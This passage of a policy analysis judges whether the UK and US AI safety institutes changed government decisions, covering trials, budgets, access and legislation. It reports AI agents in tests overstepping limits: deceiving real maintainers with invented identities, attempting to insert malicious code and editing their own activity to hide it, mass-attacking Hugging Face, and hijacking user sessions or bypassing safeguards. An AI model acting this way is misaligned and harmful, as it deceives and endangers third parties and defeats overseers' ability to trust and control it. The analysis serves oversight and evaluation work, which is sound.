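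In one trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). AI models had been doing well on written biology tests, so the result is a reason not to assume that a good written answer will lead to a working pathogen. A novice with excellent instructions may still contaminate the samples or handle them badly.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than the percentages suggest, because so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a real effect. The result is about two and a half times as likely if AI made no difference as it is if AI doubled the chance of success. A minister who had thought those two possibilities equally likely should put the chance of doubling at about 28%. The group with AI also did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

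The trial used models from mid-2025, and its results may not hold for later ones. It also did not include trained biologists, who have the laboratory skills that novices lack and might benefit more from a model's advice. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with new models and different participants, which takes months, while a developer can release several models in a year.

Other tests are about how long protections would last. In October 2026 AISI examined protein models that anyone can download and whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked, but AISI concluded that its effect might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own data. AISI also tested whether AI agents could rebuild specialised biology tools from published descriptions. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will do less to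 stop attackers from obtaining equivalent ones.

Ministers should therefore change their views only a little in response to a biology result, whether it is alarming or reassuring. High scores on written questions are poor evidence that novices can make weapons, and one small trial does little to show that they cannot. A larger trial with current models could justify a much bigger change, and an institute would spend its money better on that than on another set of written questions.

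### An accident during testing

Loss of control is hard to test for because it depends on what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. AISI's RepliBench tests the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission. A high score would show that a model had those skills, but not that it would use them that way.

AISI's most vivid evidence about what models tend to do came from an accident. In July 2026 it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. The testers gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

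AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

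AISI thinks the agents did all this to complete the challenge they were set. Nobody had told them to deceive people or forbidden it. In several runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it had to exceed the intended limits to succeed, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not determine how far the agents believed the people they deceived were real.

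The figures cannot be used to estimate a general rate of misbehaviour. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action, but the runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations, where no real person could be harmed. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model carried out an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

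These results should convince a minister that a capable agent pursuing a difficult task may deceive strangers if nothing prevents it. That is a good reason to supervise such agents closely wherever people use them with few restrictions, including inside AI companies. The results are much weaker evidence that humanity could permanently lose control of AI. The agents did not try to break out of AISI's closed test environment, and AISI's staff stopped them within an hour of noticing. A forecaster who thought permanent loss of control very unlikely might reasonably raise the estimate, but the accident does not show by how much.

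### The cost of finding out

The July accident also shows that tests can cause harm, because it exposed members of the public to agents that were trying to trick them.

The agents acted between 25 and 28 July, and AISI noticed only when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. It found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. In a similar case, Irregular told an OpenAI model to attack a fictional target, but the target's name matched a real web address and an error had left the test connected to the internet. OpenAI (2026) says the model exploited the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation.

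A government deciding whether an institute is worth its price should count the risk that testing itself causes an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that testing has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs £1 billion. The expected cost would be £10 million a year, about 15% of AISI's current budget. The institute could still be worth funding, but the case for it would be slightly weaker, and weaker still if testers took fewer precautions.

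The accident also led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI did not announce that it could resume most of its testing until the start of October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. These changes are sensible, but they may make the tests less realistic. An agent without internet access cannot deceive a stranger online, so the same test would no longer reveal that it might.

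### Testing by permission

AISI could run these tests only because developers let it, and a company that gives permission can also influence the test conditions. After the July accident, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It has good reasons to be careful, but if it approves fewer requests, AISI will learn less about what OpenAI's models can do without their protections, which would matter if somebody stole one.

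A developer also decides which version of a model the testers receive. The improvement in Mythos Preview between April and May came from a newer version of the same model, and AISI noted that later versions can meaningfully change its estimates without any new release. A test before launch may therefore measure a different model from the one customers use.

In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to give the institute a basis in law, which they called critical to its power and independence. Two years later the institute still said its access came from collaboration with companies.

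Institutes do not need permission to test open-weight models. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American models on cyber skills (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But once a model is available to download, criminals can get it as soon as the testers do.

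AISI has measured how much warning tests of closed models provide. Two open-weight (downloadable) models released in 2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months. If the newer gap also applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, an open-weight model with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027. Testing a closed model can therefore give ministers a rough date by which to prepare, provided its developer agrees to the test.

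The public usually sees less than ministers do. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that by December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models but had shared its results mainly within government and with companies. That month it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public account of trends across its two years of testing, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presented as a way to cut through hype and misinformation. AISI has since published much more, but it still cannot release some results because they contain sensitive material. If people hear nothing alarming about a company's model, they cannot tell whether AISI found no danger, kept its findings private, or never tested the model.

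## Whether the findings changed government decisions

An AI safety institute is worth funding as a source of information only if its findings change someone's decisions. Checking this means comparing what the institute learned with what ministers or companies did next, and asking what they would have done without that information.

Checking whether findings changed government decisions will miss some of the institutes' influence. AISI shares many results only inside government, and ministers rarely explain which evidence changed their minds. The check can also give the institutes too much credit, because a minister who acts soon after a test may be reacting to a frightening news story.

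### Britain's promised law

In February 2024 Conservative ministers, replying to a consultation on AI regulation, wrote that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once people understood the risks better. Labour won the election that July and said in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In November Ilott and Leung wrote that evaluations gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". By then the institute had tested 16 models.

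Ministers have not introduced that law, and their answers to questions about it gradually changed:

- In March 2025 an MP asked about giving the institute regulatory powers. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, cited the government's "ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- In July 2025 Clark answered a similar question without mentioning new legislation. She said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", as Parallel Parliament records, which means where a bank or a hospital uses them.
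- In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, also pointed to existing regulators.
- In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, told MPs that the government was building expertise through the institute, developing private firms that check AI systems, and regulating at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief.

In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords was still proposing that a committee of both Houses examine a possible AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government's policy update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI.

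There is a reasonable case for this delay. A law written in 2024 would probably have focused on chatbots that answer questions, whereas the worst incidents of 2026 involved agents acting on their own. Ministers who waited can now write rules that cover those agents. Winter and Bullock recommend a similar approach.

The government kept open the option of legislating, but ministers never said what finding would count as understanding the risks well enough to use it. AISI tested more than 30 models and found ways round the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. If those results had guided policy, ministers would probably have moved towards a law or explained which result had reassured them. In July 2025 Clark instead cited the economic benefits of AI and the expertise of existing regulators, neither of which AISI had tested. The decision not to legislate seems to have depended very little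 on what the institute found.

The government's tone changed on 12 October 2026, when Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, "We will legislate wherever necessary", but the commitments were weaker. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would "explore" changing its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, to cover AI systems that evade human oversight. It would also look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

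Narayan explained the urgency by citing "extraordinary predictions" that the public had heard in recent weeks from AI companies and their employees. He also spoke after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers. AISI's work may have helped officials take these accounts seriously, but the accounts came mostly from companies, victims of the break-ins and people who had resigned.

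He compared the institute with the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children working in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so the government appointed four inspectors. The example supports the claim that laws need experts to enforce them. But AISI, unlike the inspectorate, has no law to enforce, so developers can ignore the findings of its more than a hundred technical experts without breaking any rule.

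### What companies did with test results

The clearest case of a finding that changed a decision involved a company. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers could take control of a user's session about half the time by combining ordinary software flaws with a trick that hijacked the AI system. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

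OpenAI had already released the product, so its own testers had evidently missed the flaws. The company might have found them later, or an attacker might have found them first. The government's test got them fixed sooner, which was useful whether or not AI ever threatens humanity.

Narayan claimed in December 2025 that the British institute regularly achieves the same thing, working with developers to find and fix weaknesses "before they are widely used", according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. The developers' safety documents support his claim, listing several weaknesses that AISI found. Most such repairs are in the developer's interest, though, because a company loses customers if a stranger can take over their accounts, and a filter is usually cheap to improve.

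Findings are harder to act on when doing so would delay a launch. On 16 June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release, including one that could let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic released the models "regardless". The minister who replied confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch and did not dispute the rest. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the exchange.

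The peer's account doesn't rule out that Anthropic strengthened some safeguards before release, or judged that the remaining weaknesses were hard for an ordinary user to find. But if the account is right, AISI found a dangerous weakness in time, as its founders had hoped, and the British government could only advise. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister answered that regulators in each sector were best placed to handle the risks.

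The US government then used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models. One peer said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Another peer understood that the American government had acted because of security flaws, though nobody in the debate said whether these were the flaws AISI had found. British ministers learned that a foreign government could take a product away from British users within hours.

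### The response to the spring cyber results

Cyber defence is the area where British ministers most clearly acted after a test. In spring 2026 AISI showed that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network without human help. By mid-June the government had advised companies and regulators, and the NCSC and AISI had published joint guidance on preparing defences for frontier AI, according to Westminster Brief. A minister told the Lords that many basic precautions would make the new models less effective.

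In October the Cabinet Office reported that two pilot projects had helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in the government's own systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that officials used frontier models in a series of internal events to find more than 400 software flaws, which they then repaired. Narayan said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time the government takes to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

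The faster repairs are worth more if AI attackers work quickly. In AISI's hardest test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. At that speed, an attacker running one copy of the model could make about 78 attempts in 50 days, but only about 12 in eight days. The faster repairs therefore help, but they don't make the government safe, because 12 attempts may still be enough and a real weakness may take less time to exploit than a whole simulated network.

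Some of this might have happened without the institute. The NCSC had warned since early 2024 that AI would increase cyberattacks. Anthropic also restricts its Mythos models to approved organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so ministers would have had some warning without an institute. Narayan credited the faster repairs to the monitoring service, which may well have improved for reasons unrelated to AISI's tests.

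AISI probably contributed speed and credibility. A developer has a commercial reason to make its model sound powerful, and some sceptics thought the claims about Mythos Preview were hype. Without its own tests, the government would have had to decide whether to believe Anthropic. Officials who had watched a model complete the attack could recommend urgent repairs with more confidence. That effect is modest, but it can still be worth having because repairs are cheap.

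### Where the new money went

On 28 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a Budget that included large sums for AI security. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), an industry body's summary, list the main items:

- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new laboratory
- £120 million more for AISI
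- £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will look for weaknesses across the country's networks
- £60 million for the first phase of a "Cyber Shield", which will develop AI agents for defence
- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents

The sums do not closely follow the strength of the evidence. Biology received the largest single sum on the list, although anyone's evidence about it is much weaker than AISI's cyber results, and the best-known laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. Ministers may have been thinking about how bad a biological attack would be, which is a reasonable basis for spending. The new laboratory will also use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That could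 also help with a natural outbreak, so part of the money would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a pathogen.

AISI's results may well have persuaded ministers to give it an extra £120 million, but results that lead a government to fund more research have not yet justified their cost. They do so only when somebody uses the later findings to protect a network, change a product or drop an unnecessary rule.

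Events also put pressure on ministers. The Straits Times reports that, just before the government outlined its plans on 24 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The PHP scare is unlikely to have produced these measures, since budgets take longer than two days to prepare, but incidents earlier in the year could have, even without AISI's help.

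### Decisions in Washington

The American centre, CAISI, has had a more difficult year, and its influence is harder to see. In August 2026 the White House finalised the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that President Trump had ordered in June, but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Reuters reports that CAISI plays a role in that testing. Because the centre stopped publishing its assessments in June, outsiders cannot tell which results reached the President's advisers or what the advisers did with them.

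There is better evidence about what prompted the administration's September decisions. The Associated Press reports that a series of policy changes followed the resignation of a little-known Anthropic engineer who warned about the dangers of AI development. On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary agreement in which leading companies promised what he called "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies comply. Trump also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers. This is surprising because the government already employs a team to measure those risks, though consulting outside experts may be sensible.

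The Associated Press quotes Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asking what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also setting up their own evaluators or hiring outside ones. The accord makes his question harder to answer, because companies can choose their auditors and limit what those auditors see. CAISI could check that work independently, but nobody has publicly given it that job.

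The White House has meanwhile brought the centre closer to itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI months before the plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions.

Moving staff closer to decision-makers could prevent the isolation that Whittlestone and Clark feared. Some people told the Associated Press that it may also give the centre more prominence and money. Others fear that officials near the President will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Advisers might use the results more even as the public and Congress learned less, which would make it harder for Congress to tell whether the centre was worth its budget.

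### A permission that another government could withdraw

In September the White House also affected what Britain could learn. The office of the US National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until the American government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models.

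On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits the reversal to lobbying by Narayan. AISI was soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

For about six weeks, the British government's access depended on a decision made in another country. This weakens the argument that an institute keeps a government's choices open. Britain can keep its staff and test networks, but most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies, which can refuse access by choice or on a president's orders. Ministers could reduce that risk by building models at home or making access a condition of selling in Britain, but not by hiring more testers at AISI.

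The episode offers some evidence that the American government makes use of early access. A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. If officials do fix weaknesses during that period, the information is changing what they do on an important matter, but they have published nothing that would let anyone check whether they do.

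### Who learned first in the Hugging Face attack

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI and two private research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published the main public accounts in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

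Governments created the institutes to minimise surprise. The institutes may have learned a good deal in private, but the accounts that told the public what had happened came from others. The victim noticed the break-in, but only the developer had the records that explained it. The private researchers could investigate because OpenAI let them.

On 25 July, five days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, AISI began the cyber challenge in which agents with open internet access deceived real people. Either OpenAI had not told AISI in time what it suspected, so the institute designed its test without a very relevant fact, or it had, and the information did not change the institute's decision to run the test.

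A duty to report incidents could help with the first problem, depending on who had to report. Polo warned that the British government's proposal might apply only to victims, meaning the operators of essential services. Under such a rule, officials in a similar case would learn that a hospital had been attacked, but might not learn that the attack came from an AI company's test. The developer's report would matter more, because the developer could say which model was involved, what the testers had told it to do and whether the same thing could happen again.

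In October the British institute, AISI, also published an analysis of why Mythos 5 attempted its attack on a public software project, and released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work step by step. This is useful because a tester who looks only at the final answer can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, as Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press. Transect would not have warned Hugging Face, but it could help investigators understand the next attack sooner.

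The government already had a well-staffed AI institute when it decided it needed another body, a £40 million unit to investigate and respond to rogue-agent incidents, which suggests that ministers also saw a gap. The division of work is sensible, since testing a model and responding to an attack need different skills, but it also shows that the expertise Britain bought in 2023 did not cover everything it needed in 2026.

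### Budgets, staff and legal standing

At the end of 2026 the two institutes were in very different positions.

| | UK AISI | CAISI (now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million, before the extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million |
| People | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams | A small staff with recent departures and no permanent director |
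| Legal basis | None of its own, despite the plan announced in 2024 | None of its own; a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies |
| Publication | Publishes many of its results | Stopped publishing its assessments of models in June 2026 |

The extra £120 million would raise AISI's funding by about 60%, to £106 million a year, if the British government spread it over three years, or by about 18% if it spread the money over ten. AISI's yearly budget does not include its priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities.

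The lack of a legal basis affects the British and American institutes differently. In Britain, a minister could shut down or redirect AISI without asking Parliament, but no minister has wanted to. In the United States, CAISI's latest director resigned a few months after replacing the one dismissed in April. The head of NIST now also runs the centre, according to the Associated Press. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing. A law could require it to publish, and would put Congress in a stronger position to question it.

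AISI can also influence decisions through people, in ways published tests would not reveal. Jade Leung, who wrote the institute's first-year review with Ilott, later became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She is now the institute's vice-chair and advises the government's AI taskforce on security. De Zoete moved the other way, from Prime Minister's adviser to director of the institute. Their advice may be the largest benefit the British institute has provided, but it is very hard to measure because nobody records the bad decisions a good adviser prevented.

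### Surviving new governments and new names

Both institutes have outlasted the governments that founded them. Sunak's Conservative government created the British one, and Labour governments kept it, renamed it and raised its funding. Andy Burnham, the current Prime Minister, wants Britain to be an "honest broker" in drawing up global standards for frontier AI, according to LBC, and plans to make AI the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. The American centre stayed open when Trump succeeded Biden and has been renamed twice.

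Early critics thought the British institute might slow innovation or duplicate companies' work, as Eastern Eye recalled in August 2026. By then, the debate was mostly about whether the institute had enough power.

One explanation for this survival is that the reason for the institutes holds across different views of risk, as the capacity argument predicts. There is some evidence for this, since CAISI tested whether AI could help with cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons under both American presidents and through both renamings. In February 2025 the centre announced a partnership with Scale AI, a data company, and in October 2026 the two produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that might help either a legitimate researcher or a poisoner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models on it, and that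 they usually answered even questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

A less flattering explanation is that the reason for the institutes is loose enough to fit any policy. Under the Labour government, the science department, DSIT, said the British institute's new name reflected what the team had always focused on. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the AI industry, read the change as a turn towards defence and national security, and pointed to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The British institute's current list of priorities partly supports that reading, since it no longer includes bias. But the institute did security work from the beginning, so the core of its testing changed less than its name did.

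The American change of vocabulary was even more superficial. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps told its staff in October to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The Corps explained in its guidance that the term covered the same technologies and that security and privacy rules stayed the same.

Governments have also changed what they say the money is for. In 2023 ministers first justified the funding by the productivity gains from AI, then by the need to understand grave risks. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) returned to an economic reason, that the country would benefit from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand threats. Each reason is plausible, but the changes make it difficult to judge whether the programme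 has failed.

An institute's survival is weak evidence for either explanation, because closing it would save little money and annoy people who find it useful, including those in industry. techUK had asked the government for more AISI funding and called the increase "a welcome win", while OpenAI urged Washington to give CAISI more support. Such support could mean that companies value an independent check on their products or that they prefer voluntary tests to a regulator.

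The two institutes' records also differ too much for a single judgement about whether they have survived. Someone who accepts the capacity argument could consider the British institute a success and still think the American centre has lost much of what made it worth funding.
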